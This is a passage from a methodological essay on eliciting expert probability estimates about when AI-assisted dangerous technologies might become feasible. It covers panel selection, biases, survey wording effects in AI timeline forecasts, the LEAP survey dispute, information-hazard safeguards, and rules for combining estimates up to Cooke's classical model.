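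A separate peer review panel follows a seismic study from the first plan to the final report. Its members judge whether the evaluators have justified their conclusions, regardless of whether the members agree with them. Evaluators can reject a model if they document their reasons, but they may not keep an indefensible model at a low weight just to appear inclusive.

### When the specialists are also the advocates

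Choosing experts on molecular nanotechnology is hard because the few people who know the designs in detail are mostly the people who promote them. The 2024 guidance would suit this field badly because leading subject experts, whom it calls "proponents", make the estimates and integrators only combine them. Advocates of the designs would therefore supply most of the numbers.

Under the seismic rules, a designer of molecular assemblers would serve as a proponent and argue for a specific sequence of reactions. A critic would also serve as a proponent and argue against it. Researchers who move single atoms with scanning probe microscopes could serve as resource experts and report how often a tip puts an atom in the right place, and at what temperature. The evaluators would be surface chemists and physicists with no published position on assemblers.

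These evaluators would need weeks to learn the designs, and so would many critics. A chemist who dismisses the idea in five minutes may be drawing on long experience of similar reactions, or may be rejecting a simplified version from a magazine. One remedy is to ask critics to describe the proposed reactions to the designer's satisfaction, then say which step fails and why. The designer should likewise have to restate the objection before answering it.

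An organiser should also avoid treating the share of experts who hold a view as evidence for it. Sceptics may have a majority on a panel drawn mostly from surface chemistry, while a panel recruited at nanotechnology conferences might lean the other way. The seismic guidelines call for the range of defensible interpretations, which doesn't depend on how many people hold each one.

### Who accepts, and who pays them

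A balanced list of invitations can still produce a lopsided panel if one side declines more often. Suppose an organiser invites 20 chemists who give a device a 50% chance of working and 20 who give it 5%. The average among those invited is 27.5%. If 12 of the optimists accept but only 4 of the sceptics do, because the other sceptics think the exercise is a waste of time, the panel's average is about 39%. Organisers can check for this by publishing acceptance rates for each field and asking those who decline for a single rough estimate.

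Money is another source of bias. A researcher whose laboratory is trying to build a synthetic cell has grants that depend on the goal looking attainable, and an AI company's employee may gain if people think its product is powerful. The NRC excludes employees of the companies it licenses, and people who receive substantial support from them, unless their knowledge is unique. Its staff also quote older advice that treats a professional view as a possible conflict if it seems "unalterable by conflicting data or reason". That could disqualify both lifelong advocates and lifelong critics. The more lenient seismic guidelines allow people with conflicts to take part but recommend recording the conflict.

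Concern for their reputation can also keep experts away. The NRC wants experts who are willing to be publicly identified with their judgments. An untenured chemist may hesitate to put a 10% chance on molecular assemblers if colleagues regard the subject as science fiction. Organisers could publish the experts' names without linking them to their estimates, but then readers couldn't check whether the optimistic estimates came from people with a financial interest.

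In some fields, almost nobody is eligible under these rules. The NRC advises against elicitation when there are too few experts to represent the technical community. An organiser can recruit from neighbouring fields, but should then tell readers that the panellists understand the chemistry without being experts on the proposal itself.

### How many experts

The NRC tested its general guidance in three projects and concluded that workshops become less effective with more than six or seven people making estimates. Each expert has to present a case, question the others and take in their answers, and some of that gets lost in a large group. But two of the projects had four such experts and the third had six, so the limit is based on the organisers' impressions rather than a comparison with larger panels.

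In a very small panel, one person's answer can shift the average substantially. METR (2025), for example, put conditional questions about AI progress to 8 specialists in AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters, generalists with a measured record of accuracy who sometimes do as well as specialists. If one of the eight specialists moved from 10% to 90%, the group's average would rise by ten percentage points.

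How much extra experts help depends on whether they make the same mistakes. If σ is the typical error of one expert, n the number of experts and ρ the correlation between any two experts' errors, then the typical error of their average is

σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n).

| Experts | Independent errors (ρ = 0) | Partly shared errors (ρ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.58σ | 0.82σ |
| 6 | 0.41σ | 0.76σ |
| 12 | 0.29σ | 0.74σ |
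| 24 | 0.20σ | 0.72σ |

Going from 6 experts to 24 halves the error in their combined estimate if their mistakes are independent, but barely changes it if they trained in the same laboratories and trust the same papers. An organiser who can afford two more experts should probably choose them from a different school of thought.

For the synthetic cell, having four experts on each of the six steps would make a group of 24, which is too many for a useful discussion. Instead, six small panels could report to one team of integrators, much as the 1990 reactor study divided its questions among seven panels.

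### The briefing

Every expert should receive the same evidence file, with the main experiments, their error rates and any unpublished failures that the resource experts can supply. The NRC recommends sending it at least a month before the first workshop. In the coolant study, important design information reached the project only about a week before the interviews, so the experts had little time to use it. Experts should be trained on bias before they receive the file, because they may settle on a figure as soon as they see the data.

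Organisers of seismic studies guard against this anchoring by dividing early results by a reference value, so that experts can see which assumptions matter without seeing the absolute hazard. Organisers of a nanotechnology panel could similarly withhold famous timelines, such as Cotra's figure of a year or two, until everyone has written down a first estimate.

The file also needs a dated description of current AI systems. The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters in summer 2025 how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040, and asked again in spring 2026. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that both groups raised their expectations within those nine months. A biologist who last tried a chatbot two years ago has more to catch up on than these forecasters, who follow AI closely.

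Outdated beliefs about AI can distort even an answer about a hypothetical system. An expert told to assume a million expert-level AI biochemists may remember a chatbot that invented references, picture a million careless assistants, and add years for checking their work. If the question is about the help that today's systems give, outdated beliefs distort the estimate directly. The description of current systems should therefore list tasks from the expert's own field that they complete and tasks they fail, and the expert should have a chance to try a system on a familiar problem. The list should include failures because a vivid demonstration can make people overestimate what is likely. If preparation takes months, the organisers have to revise the description on the day the experts give their estimates.

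Practice questions teach people to state their uncertainty. An organiser might ask a chemist for 90% confidence ranges for ten published measurements, then reveal the measurements so that an overconfident chemist can widen later ranges. The NRC recommends extra exercises for very low probabilities, which few scientists have to estimate. Murray and colleagues also bring in superforecasters to question the experts about their reasons during the discussion.

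A single risk model can require up to a month of part-time work from each expert. The NRC learned from earlier seismic studies that paying outside experts helps keep them involved until they have checked the record of what they said. Payment also makes it easier for people without strong feelings about the subject to take part.

### Dangerous technologies

A panel that estimates how soon someone could build a weapon has to discuss what is stopping them. Its notes may amount to a list of obstacles, ranked by difficulty, with suggestions for removing each one. Even the evidence file can be dangerous if it brings together papers that an attacker would otherwise have to find. Researchers use the term "information hazard" for knowledge that can cause harm if it spreads.

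In December 2024, 38 scientists, some of whom had once worked towards creating mirror bacteria, published a 300-page report on the risks. Governments then wanted more evidence before deciding on controls. *Gap consolidation of the mirror life evidence base* (Fady, Winthrope and colleagues, 2026) points out that many apparent gaps in knowledge are technical barriers that keep anyone from making mirror life, so filling them indiscriminately would bring the threat closer. The paper proposes separating research that helps people prepare from research that lowers those barriers. An organiser can sort questions for a panel in the same way.

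One safeguard is to divide the questions so that each specialist sees a single step, without its purpose, and a few vetted integrators see the whole. But this conflicts with the NRC's principle that every expert should receive all the inputs. A ribosome specialist and an RNA chemist who each saw only their own step would have no chance to discover that they had made incompatible assumptions.

Organisers can also publish only the combined result. Suppose a weapon requires two steps, and the panel gives the first a 50% chance and the second 10%. The product is 5%, and it would be the same if the figures were reversed. Withholding the separate figures hides the harder step from attackers, but also from critics who could have shown that the panel misjudged it. Defenders lose those figures too. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) calls for estimates for each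 stage of a biological attack because AI may help much more with some stages than others.

A third safeguard is a security review before publication, in which specialists remove dangerous details from the draft. Readers then have to trust that the reviewers removed only dangerous details, not ones that merely embarrassed the sponsor. Secrecy can also delay criticism. Outsiders could not examine RAND's secret bomb estimates for ten years.

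A second group of vetted scientists could restore part of the scrutiny by reading the full record and publishing a verdict on whether the evidence supports the estimates, as seismic review panels do at the end of a study. These reviewers would be hard to find, partly because nobody on the first panel could serve. Anterola and colleagues want panels to include biosecurity specialists, biological-weapons experts and people who work on biodefence, and they write that the necessary network of experts still has to be built.

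## Drawing out one expert's estimate and uncertainty

After the briefing, each expert has to express what they know in numbers. A best guess alone leaves out how uncertain they are, and *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* attributes about half of the variation in its forecasts to the experts' own uncertainty. Organisers therefore want a probability distribution, which gives the possible values of a quantity and how likely each one is. Few scientists can write one down directly, so organisers ask simpler questions and build the distribution from the answers.

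### Three question formats

An organiser might ask a ribosome specialist how many months the assumed AI workers and their automated laboratories would need to assemble a working ribosome from synthetic parts.

In the **percentile format**, the specialist gives the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles for how long the work will take. There is a 5% chance that the work takes less time than the 5th percentile, and a 5% chance that it takes more than the 95th. It is equally likely to take more or less time than the 50th percentile, or median. An answer of 6, 12 and 36 months therefore means a 90% chance that the work takes between 6 and 36 months.

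Organisers often ask for the two ends of the range first, because someone who starts with a middle estimate of 12 months may stay too close to it. To check a 95th percentile of 36 months, they can ask whether the specialist would rather win an imaginary prize if the work takes longer than that, or if a 20-sided die shows a 1, which has a 5% chance. A specialist who prefers to bet on the delay thinks its chance is higher than 5%, and should raise the 95th percentile.

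The **four-point format** asks for the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess and the expert's confidence that the truth lies between the two ends. Suppose the specialist answers 8, 24 and 12 months, with 60% confidence. A colleague might give a range with 80% confidence, so the organisers can't compare the two until they have rescaled both to a common level. If L is the lowest value, U the highest, B the best guess, C the stated confidence and S the common level, the usual rule is

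new lower end = B − (B − L) × S/C

new upper end = B + (U − B) × S/C.

To widen the 60% interval to a 90% interval, the organiser multiplies the distance from the best guess to each end by 90/60, or 1.5. The lower end becomes 12 − 4 × 1.5 = 6 months, and the upper end becomes 12 + 12 × 1.5 = 30 months.

This rule is simple but somewhat arbitrary. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve, a 90% interval is 1.95 times as wide as a 60% interval, not 1.5 times as the rule assumes. Multiplying can also produce impossible values, such as a new lower end of minus 4 months when the expert's lowest value is 3 months and their confidence is 50%. Using the logarithms of the times prevents this.

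| How the organiser rescales 8–24 months from 60% to 90% | Lower end | Upper end |
|---|---|---|
| Usual rule | 6 months | 30 months |
| Usual rule applied to logarithms | 6.5 months | 34 months |
| Bell curve on each side of the best guess | 4 months | 35 months |

The specialist said none of these things. Organisers should keep the original four numbers and show the specialist the rescaled range before using it.

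The **roulette method** is part of the Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF), a set of procedures and forms by the statisticians Tony O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley. The expert first states the plausible limits. The organiser divides the range between them into bins, and the expert distributes chips among the bins. With 20 chips, each one represents a probability of 5%. The ribosome specialist might place them like this:

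| Months | 0–6 | 6–12 | 12–18 | 18–24 | 24–30 | 30–36 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 1 | 8 | 6 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

The specialist has put 18 of the 20 chips on times up to 24 months, which gives a 90% chance of finishing within that time. The organiser then fits a smooth curve to the chips and tells the specialist some of what it implies. If the curve gives a 3% chance of more than 36 months and that seems too low, the specialist can move the chips and try again. The method suits people who think in pictures, but 20 chips can't express a probability of 1% because each chip represents 5%.

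In all three formats, a question about how long the work will take has to allow for failure. If the specialist sees a 10% chance that nobody will ever assemble the ribosome this way, the 95th percentile can't be a number of months. The organiser can instead ask for the chance of success within 20 years, then ask for the percentiles assuming the work succeeds.

### Biases and what reduces them

People usually give ranges that are too narrow. Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa asked students at Harvard for the 1st and 99th percentiles of quantities with known values. The true value should have fallen outside the range 2% of the time, but it did so about 40% of the time. After the students had seen their results and practised, the figure fell to about 23%, still more than ten times what it should have been.

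The four-point format is meant to reduce overconfidence by letting people choose a range and then say how likely it is to contain the truth, instead of asking for a range with a prescribed probability. In 2010 Andrew Speirs-Bridge and colleagues reported three studies in which epidemiologists and ecologists used it to predict disease rates and the sizes of marine animal populations. When rescaled to 80% confidence, the experts' ranges contained the truth 68% of the time. In the two studies that compared formats, experts were about 0.6 standard deviations less overconfident with the four-point format than with one that prescribed 80% confidence. The studies had so few experts that the size of the benefit is very uncertain and could be close to zero.

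Anchoring is the tendency of people's estimates to shift toward a number they have just seen. In 1987 Gregory Northcraft and Margaret Neale had estate agents value a house after touring it and reading an information booklet. The booklets differed only in the asking price and figures derived from it. The agents insisted that the asking price had not influenced them, but their valuations moved by 41% of the difference between the high and low prices. Business students' valuations moved by 48%, so the agents' experience did little to reduce the effect.

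One remedy is to ask experts why the anchor might be wrong. In 2000, Thomas Mussweiler, Fritz Strack and Tim Pfeiffer suggested to German car experts that a used car was worth either 2,800 or 5,000 marks. The two groups' own valuations differed by about 1,000 marks, but by only about 350 when the experimenter also asked for arguments against the suggested price. Similarly, a chemist who has read that nanotechnology will take a year or two could list reasons it might take less time and reasons it might take more before giving an estimate.

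Availability means judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. An expert working from a list of obstacles may therefore forget the ones that aren't on it. Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein measured this in 1978 with a chart of reasons why a car won't start. People who saw the full chart put about 8% of failures under "all other problems". Others saw a chart that left out several of the main causes. Their figure for "all other problems" should have risen to about 47% to include those causes, but it was only 14%. Experienced mechanics were also insensitive to what was missing.

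Putting the missing causes back remedies this, and in this experiment it made a difference of about 33 percentage points. For a new technology, nobody has a complete list of the obstacles. An organiser can ask each expert to list obstacles alone, then combine the lists and send the result to everyone before they estimate anything. The combined list will still omit obstacles that no one on the panel has encountered.

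People often leave delays out of their estimates. In a study published in 1994, Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross asked students when they would finish their theses. On average the students expected to need 34 days, or 49 if everything went as badly as possible, but they took 56. In another experiment, the optimistic bias disappeared when students recalled how long similar assignments had taken and described how the current one could turn out the same way. Recalling past assignments alone did not remove the bias.

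An organiser could ask the ribosome specialist how long their last three projects took compared with what was planned. The specialist should then leave out delays that the assumed AI would remove, such as a month spent analysing data. Simply adding time to every forecast about AI would be a mistake, because experts can also underestimate its progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert had substantially underestimated AI's progress on a hard programming benchmark.

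### How wording changes a date

Two questions that seem to mean the same thing can produce very different dates, even from unbiased experts. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) describes a well-known example, an October 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers. Some researchers estimated when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Others estimated when machines could do the same for every occupation. Both groups were told to consider whether this was feasible and to ignore whether anyone would adopt the machines.

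| Question | Answers | 10% chance by | 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task | 1,714 | 2027 | 2047 |
| Every occupation | 774 | 2037 | 2116 |

The estimated date for machines being able to do every occupation is 69 years later than the date for every task. This is inconsistent, because an occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Grace and colleagues also found gaps of more than 60 years in their 2016 and 2022 surveys, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

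The researchers don't know the cause, but they point out that the questions differed in other ways. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. People asked about occupations had first estimated dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had then named an occupation they expected to be among the last automated. Thinking of a difficult case may have made the obstacles easier to imagine, much as the full chart made car faults easier to imagine.

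Someone who quotes only 2047 or only 2116 is therefore reporting an effect of the question's wording as well as the experts' opinion. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends combining both questions. With some other changes to the analysis, this gives a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. This wide range is harder to quote than a single year, but it doesn't hide the disagreement between the two versions.

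Estimates also depend on whether the organiser fixes the probability and asks for the year ("In how many years will there be a 50% chance?") or fixes the year and asks for the probability ("How likely is it within 20 years?"). In theory, both questions give points on the same curve of probability over time. The survey team gave each researcher one version throughout. For the question about tasks, the 50% point was 17 years away when the survey fixed the probabilities at 10%, 50% and 90%, and 34 years away when it fixed the years, usually at 10, 20 and 50.

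Nobody has shown which version is more accurate. The offered years may act as anchors, since a list that runs to 50 years suggests that 50 years is a reasonable time to wait. The offered probabilities could have a similar effect, because a person who must name a year for 90% can't leave most of the probability on "much later or never".

In a survey of thousands, researchers can give different versions of a question to random groups and compare the average answers. A panel of six is too small for this, but its organiser can ask each expert both versions on different days. Suppose a chemist says there is a 50% chance within 17 years and later gives a 35% chance within 20 years. These answers contradict each other, since the chance can't be lower over a longer period. The organiser can point this out and ask the chemist which answer they would change.

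Organisers can catch some misunderstandings even earlier. In *FAQ*, a defence of the survey's methods, Grace explains that the team asks test respondents to think aloud about what each question means to them. However, Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence objected to how the questions were framed.

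The dates from 2023 are now mainly of historical interest, because the researchers gave them before three years of rapid progress. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the newest comparable survey for LEAP in April and May 2026. It defined AGI as a commercial AI system that can do at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every primarily non-physical occupation better than 90% of the professionals in that occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median year for AGI was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

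The 2047 figures from the two surveys can't be compared directly. The older question included physical work and required machines to be cheaper than people. For the newer one, respondents gave a year assuming that more than half of the LEAP panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The median expert gave that condition an 80% chance, so for an overall chance of 50%, the conditional chance must reach 0.5/0.8, or 62.5%. The experts' conditional median is 2050 and their 75% point is 2065, so the unconditional 50% date lies between those years. This is approximate, because the medians summarise different people's answers.

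### The dispute over LEAP's three scenarios

LEAP's first wave, in summer 2025, described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI would outcompete any human software engineer and independently develop new cures for cancer. In November 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute announced that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress. Two criticisms followed, one about the choice of scenarios and one about what the 23% meant.

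*A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), by the forum writer Yarrow Bouchard, criticized the survey's slowest scenario for describing very fast progress. In that scenario, AI could handle about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots could load and unload a dishwasher in some homes. Bouchard wanted a scenario in which AI largely stagnates. The question might have anchored people to high expectations by calling so much progress "slow" and offering nothing slower.

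One of the LEAP report's authors replied that panellists had to choose only the best match, so someone who expected less progress could still choose the slow scenario. More scenarios would have made a long survey longer, and other questions covered a wider range of outcomes. Some participants had even objected that the slow scenario had already happened. Bouchard answered that the best-match rule doesn't prevent anchoring, and that measuring the effect of a wording requires trying at least two. Bouchard seems right, because even if a pessimist could answer the question, the descriptions may still have changed what the pessimist expected.

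The second criticism was easier to settle. Respondents had forecast "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each scenario at the end of 2030, not the probability of rapid progress. These are different quantities. For example, someone who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may be 90% sure that the candidate will win.

Suppose an expert sees a 10% chance of rapid progress. If it happens, the expert expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid". If it doesn't, the expert still expects 20% to choose it, since people disagree about what they see. The average expected share is

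0.1 × 90% + 0.9 × 20% = 27%.

The expert would correctly answer 27%, and readers would think the expert sees a 27% chance of rapid progress, nearly three times the real figure.

titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, adds that the best answer depends on the scoring rule. LEAP penalises the square of the error, which rewards giving the average, or 27% here. A rule that penalised the plain size of the error would reward giving the median, which is 20%, because that is the share the expert expects in nine cases out of ten. Panellists were unlikely to work any of this out in the middle of a survey. At least one of them, a superforecaster, had misunderstood the question, and since the report's own authors had described it incorrectly, others probably had too.

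The organisers defended the design because it lets them score the forecasts. People may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, but anyone can count the panel's votes. They also trust the panel's collective verdict more than any single expert's. But they accepted that the description was wrong and corrected it by early December 2025. The report now states that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will choose the rapid scenario. The organisers maintained that the error had little effect on the report's five main findings, each supported by several kinds of evidence, and titotal called this a fair point.

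The correction fixes the description but doesn't show what the panellists believed. titotal suggests first asking the expert for their own probability of each scenario, then asking them to predict the panel's votes. Only the prediction can be scored, but most readers want to know the probability. For a later wave, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports conditional forecasts, in which people estimate harm under specified scenarios of AI progress. The scenario descriptions can still influence these forecasts.

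### Very small probabilities

Scientists judging whether someone could soon build a dangerous technology may have to distinguish a chance of 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 1,000,000. People tend to answer in round percentages, so "1%" can mean anything from 1 in 100 to "almost impossible, but I don't want to say zero". Grace discusses this concern about the survey of AI researchers, whose median answer for human extinction or a similar outcome was 5% in most versions of the question. It is reassuring that answers were consistent across several wordings, but this doesn't show how people would answer on a different scale.

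The response scale can greatly change an estimate. Bouchard cites a 2023 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute about the chance of human extinction by 2100. When people answered in percentages, the median was 5%. When they answered in the form "1 in X" and saw the chances of some other events, such as being struck by lightning, it was 1 in 15 million, or 750,000 times lower. The LEAP author replied that this is a problem of measuring low probabilities and shouldn't be confused with the effects of phrasing in general, but it is still a serious problem for an organiser who needs a low probability.

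The second version used both odds and comparison events, so the result doesn't show how much each contributed. It also doesn't show that 1 in 15 million is the better answer. Comparison events can anchor experts, since a list of very rare events suggests a very small answer. An organiser could include events across the whole range from 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 million and ask experts to place the new event between two of them.

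People can be overconfident even when they state their confidence as odds. In 1977 Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein asked people which of two causes of death was more common and what odds they would give that they were right. When people gave odds of 1,000 to 1, they should have been wrong about once in 1,000 answers, but they were wrong more than once in ten.

Organisers can rarely give experts this kind of feedback on real forecasts. Suppose an expert gives 1,000 unrelated events a 1 in 1,000 chance each, and none of them happens. If the expert is right, the chance that none would happen is 37%. If the true chance of each event is ten times smaller, it is 90%. A thousand forecasts are barely enough to distinguish these cases, and no panel makes that many about new weapons.

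Breaking an event into steps lets the expert estimate several moderate probabilities instead of one tiny one. If a project must pass five obstacles and has a 10% chance of passing each one it reaches, its overall chance is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. Multiplying the probabilities on paper avoids the mistakes people make when they combine them in their heads. In an experiment by Maya Bar-Hillel, most participants preferred betting on drawing a red marble seven times in a row from a bag that was 90% red, which has a 48% chance, to betting on a single draw with a 50% chance.

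In 1994, Donald MacGregor and J. Scott Armstrong tested whether people estimate a quantity more accurately by estimating its parts and multiplying them. In experiments with 280 people, this method improved accuracy when the quantity was extreme and highly uncertain, but often reduced it otherwise. The probabilities of rare events are arguably extreme and uncertain in the same sense, though the experiments didn't include them.

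The way organisers divide an event also affects the estimate. In 1994, Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler asked people for the chance that a random death in the United States was from natural causes. The average answer was 58%. When other participants estimated the chances of heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, their answers added up to 73%. Listing alternative routes to a disaster can therefore raise its estimated probability, while listing the steps that one route requires can lower it. Small errors also multiply along a route, as they did for the overconfident chemist's five steps, so organisers should ask for a range at every step and calculate how much the ranges change the final estimate.

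## Discussing and combining estimates

After each expert has given a private estimate, the organiser has to turn the estimates into something a decision-maker can use. The experts can talk until they agree, or the organiser can combine their separate estimates with a formula. Most procedures mix the two, and the mix affects how much the experts learn from each other and how much pressure they feel to conform.

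### Three group procedures

Delphi keeps the experts apart and anonymous, so a junior chemist can contradict a famous one without risk. But the experts can't question each other directly, so a misunderstanding may last through every round. *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements* (Hanea, Burgman and colleagues) mentions an attempt to elicit probability distributions by Delphi that was considerably delayed, possibly for this reason.

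The IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate) adds a discussion between two rounds of private estimates. *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, by Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, recommends 10 to 20 participants, who first research the questions and answer them alone. The organisers then send out a graph of everyone's estimates under code names. The experts discuss it by email, on a website or in a meeting, while a facilitator asks what could make the true value unusually high or low. Everyone then gives a second estimate in private, and the organisers combine these mathematically. The guide advises sending background information only after the first round, because experts may anchor on it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission instead sends its evidence file before the first workshop.

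An expert can use SHELF's roulette method alone, but SHELF also has a procedure for groups. A small panel meets in a workshop, and each member writes down a private judgement before seeing the others'. After discussing the differences, the panel agrees on a single distribution. Members only have to agree that it is what a rational, impartial observer would believe after listening to them, even if their own beliefs differ.

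| | Delphi | IDEA | SHELF |
|---|---|---|---|
| What experts see between estimates | A summary of answers and reasons, without names | Every estimate, under code names | Every member's judgement |
| When they talk | Never directly | Between the two rounds | After the private judgements |
| Whether they seek agreement | Originally yes, now often no | No | Yes, on the impartial observer's view |
| Where the final figure comes from | Usually the median or mean of the last round | A formula applied to the second estimates | The group's agreed distribution |

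Delphi needs so little personal contact that Lorenz and Fritz could run it with a panel of language models. Researchers have used IDEA to assess new technology. In *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020*, participants submitted emerging issues in bioengineering, scored them privately, discussed them and scored them again. But discussion doesn't catch every misunderstanding. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) had to discard two people's answers after an IDEA workshop with cybersecurity experts because the two had misread the question.

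### Whether discussion improves accuracy

In 1999, Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed the experiments on Delphi. In 12 studies, Delphi groups were more accurate than a plain average of estimates from individuals who had no contact with each other. They were less accurate in two studies and about equal in two. Compared with ordinary discussion groups, they were more accurate in five comparisons, less accurate in one and tied in two. Many of the participants were students answering general-knowledge questions, so these results may not apply to chemists judging a new technology.

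The best evidence on IDEA comes from a forecasting tournament that a US intelligence research agency began in 2011. Over four years, 150 participants in the IDEA groups answered questions such as whether Turkey would release the Kurdish leader Abdullah Öcalan by a certain date. Hanea and colleagues measured accuracy with the Brier score, which is based on the squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome. Most participants scored better after discussion. In Hanea, McBride and colleagues (2017), *Investigate Discuss Estimate Aggregate for structured expert judgement*, IDEA also performed well compared with an equally weighted average and with a prediction market, in which people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens.

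However, the tournament had no control group that answered twice without talking, so a second look at the question may have caused some or all of the improvement. People who commented more and shared more material had better scores, but they may have been keener forecasters. Participants became more confident after discussion, and the increase had no clear connection with how active they had been. Their confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy, so a panel shouldn't defer to whoever sounds most certain.

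Discussion can correct errors in a group's estimates, as an example in Hemming and colleagues' guide shows. A group estimated the density of crown-of-thorns starfish on part of the Great Barrier Reef. Before discussion, the mean was 10.16 because one participant had given a huge figure, while everyone else had answered 0.50 or less. After discussion, three people changed their answers and the mean fell to 0.32, close to the true value of 0.14. Using the median of the original answers would also have removed most of the error, since it was at most 0.50. But the median couldn't have shown whether the participant with the huge figure had made a mistake or knew something the others didn't.

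Discussion can also produce agreement without improving accuracy. In 2011 Jan Lorenz, Heiko Rauhut and colleagues had 144 students in Zurich estimate facts about geography and crime several times. When students could see others' answers, their estimates moved closer together and they became more confident, but the group as a whole did not become more accurate.

The RAND bomb panel's convergence is not by itself evidence of accuracy, because estimates can converge without anyone learning anything. Suppose five chemists expect a technology to take 5, 10, 15, 20 and 50 years, an average of 20. Each then moves halfway towards the average out of politeness, so their estimates become 12.5, 15, 17.5, 20 and 35 years. The average is still 20, but the range has shrunk from 45 years to 22.5. If the technology actually takes 8 years, the range no longer includes the correct answer.

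Organisers can check why estimates changed by keeping the first-round estimates and asking everyone who changes an answer to name the fact or argument that persuaded them. Learning that a reaction needs ultra-high vacuum is a good reason to change an estimate, but being far from the rest of the group is not. Hanea and colleagues note growing evidence that Delphi estimates improve between rounds only when the feedback includes people's reasons as well as their numbers.

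### Combining probabilities

Suppose five chemists estimate the chance that a specified AI workforce could build a molecular assembler within five years. They answer 0.1%, 2%, 10%, 20% and 50%.

The mean is 16.4% and the median is 10%. For the geometric mean of odds, the organiser converts each probability p into odds, p/(1 − p), which gives about 0.001, 0.020, 0.111, 0.25 and 1. The fifth root of their product is 0.056, which converts back to a probability of 0.056/1.056, or 5.3%. The highest of the three results is about three times the lowest, although all three come from the same chemists' answers.

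| Estimates | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1%, 2%, 10%, 20%, 50% | 16.4% | 10% | 5.3% |
| The same, with 0.1% changed to 0.001% | 16.4% | 10% | 2.2% |
| The same, with 50% changed to 90% | 24.4% | 10% | 8.0% |

When an event is unlikely, the mean depends heavily on the highest answers and barely changes whether the lowest answer is one in a thousand or one in a hundred thousand. The geometric mean of odds is much more sensitive to that difference. This is useful if the lowest expert has thought carefully about very small probabilities, but harmful if they typed a few extra zeros to mean "no". A single answer of exactly 0% makes the whole result 0%, whatever the other four experts believe. The median avoids both problems, but it would stay the same even if the two most optimistic chemists became nearly certain.

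Supporters of geometric averaging value a property statisticians call external Bayesianity. Suppose a new experiment doubles everyone's odds. The geometric mean gives the same answer whether the chemists update before the organiser combines their estimates or the organiser updates the combined figure afterwards. The ordinary mean gives 24.5% if the chemists update first and 28.2% if the organiser updates afterwards. This consistency doesn't show which rule is more accurate on real forecasts.

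Organisers should choose the rule for combining estimates before they see the answers, or they may be tempted to choose one that gives the result they like. They should also publish the individual estimates, so that readers can apply a different rule.

### Combining ranges

Combining several experts' ranges by averaging their percentiles can give badly misleading results. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, imagine one expert whose 5th and 95th percentiles are 0 and 1, and another whose percentiles are 10 and 11. Averaging them gives a 90% range of 5 to 6, which is as narrow as either expert's own range and contains only values that both consider very unlikely.

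The alternative is to average the distributions by averaging the probabilities the experts give to each possible value. In this example, half of the combined probability lies roughly between 0 and 1 and half roughly between 10 and 11, so the result preserves the disagreement. This method takes more work because the organiser needs each expert's whole distribution instead of three numbers.

*Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) examined 33 professional elicitations conducted since 2006. In 18 of them, the ranges from averaged percentiles missed the true values so badly that chance was an unlikely explanation, by the usual 5% standard. Hemming and colleagues acknowledge this evidence and call for more research, but they still recommend averaging percentiles in IDEA because it is quick and participants understand it.

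Even someone who only wants a single best estimate can benefit from asking experts for ranges. In one elicitation, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 ground beef samples had tested positive for *Salmonella*. The true number was 200. The average of the experts' medians was 533, but when the organisers averaged the full distributions and took the median of the result, they got a figure close to 200.

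### Cooke's classical model

So far every expert has had equal weight. In the 1980s Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, developed a method called the classical model, which gives more weight to experts who have shown they are good at stating their uncertainty. The experts give their 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles for the quantities that matter and for N seed questions, whose answers they don't know but the organisers know or soon will.

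The three percentiles divide the possible values into four bins. If an expert is well calibrated, 5% of the true values should fall below the 5th percentile, 45% between the 5th and the 50th, 45% between the 50th and the 95th, and 5% above the 95th. These expected shares are p = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05). Let s = (s₁, s₂, s₃, s₄) be the shares that actually fall in each bin. The organiser calculates

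R = 2N × [s₁ ln(s₁/0.05) + s₂ ln(s₂/0.45) + s₃ ln(s₃/0.45) + s₄ ln(s₄/0.05)],

where an empty bin contributes zero. R is zero if the actual shares match the expected ones, and it grows as they move apart.

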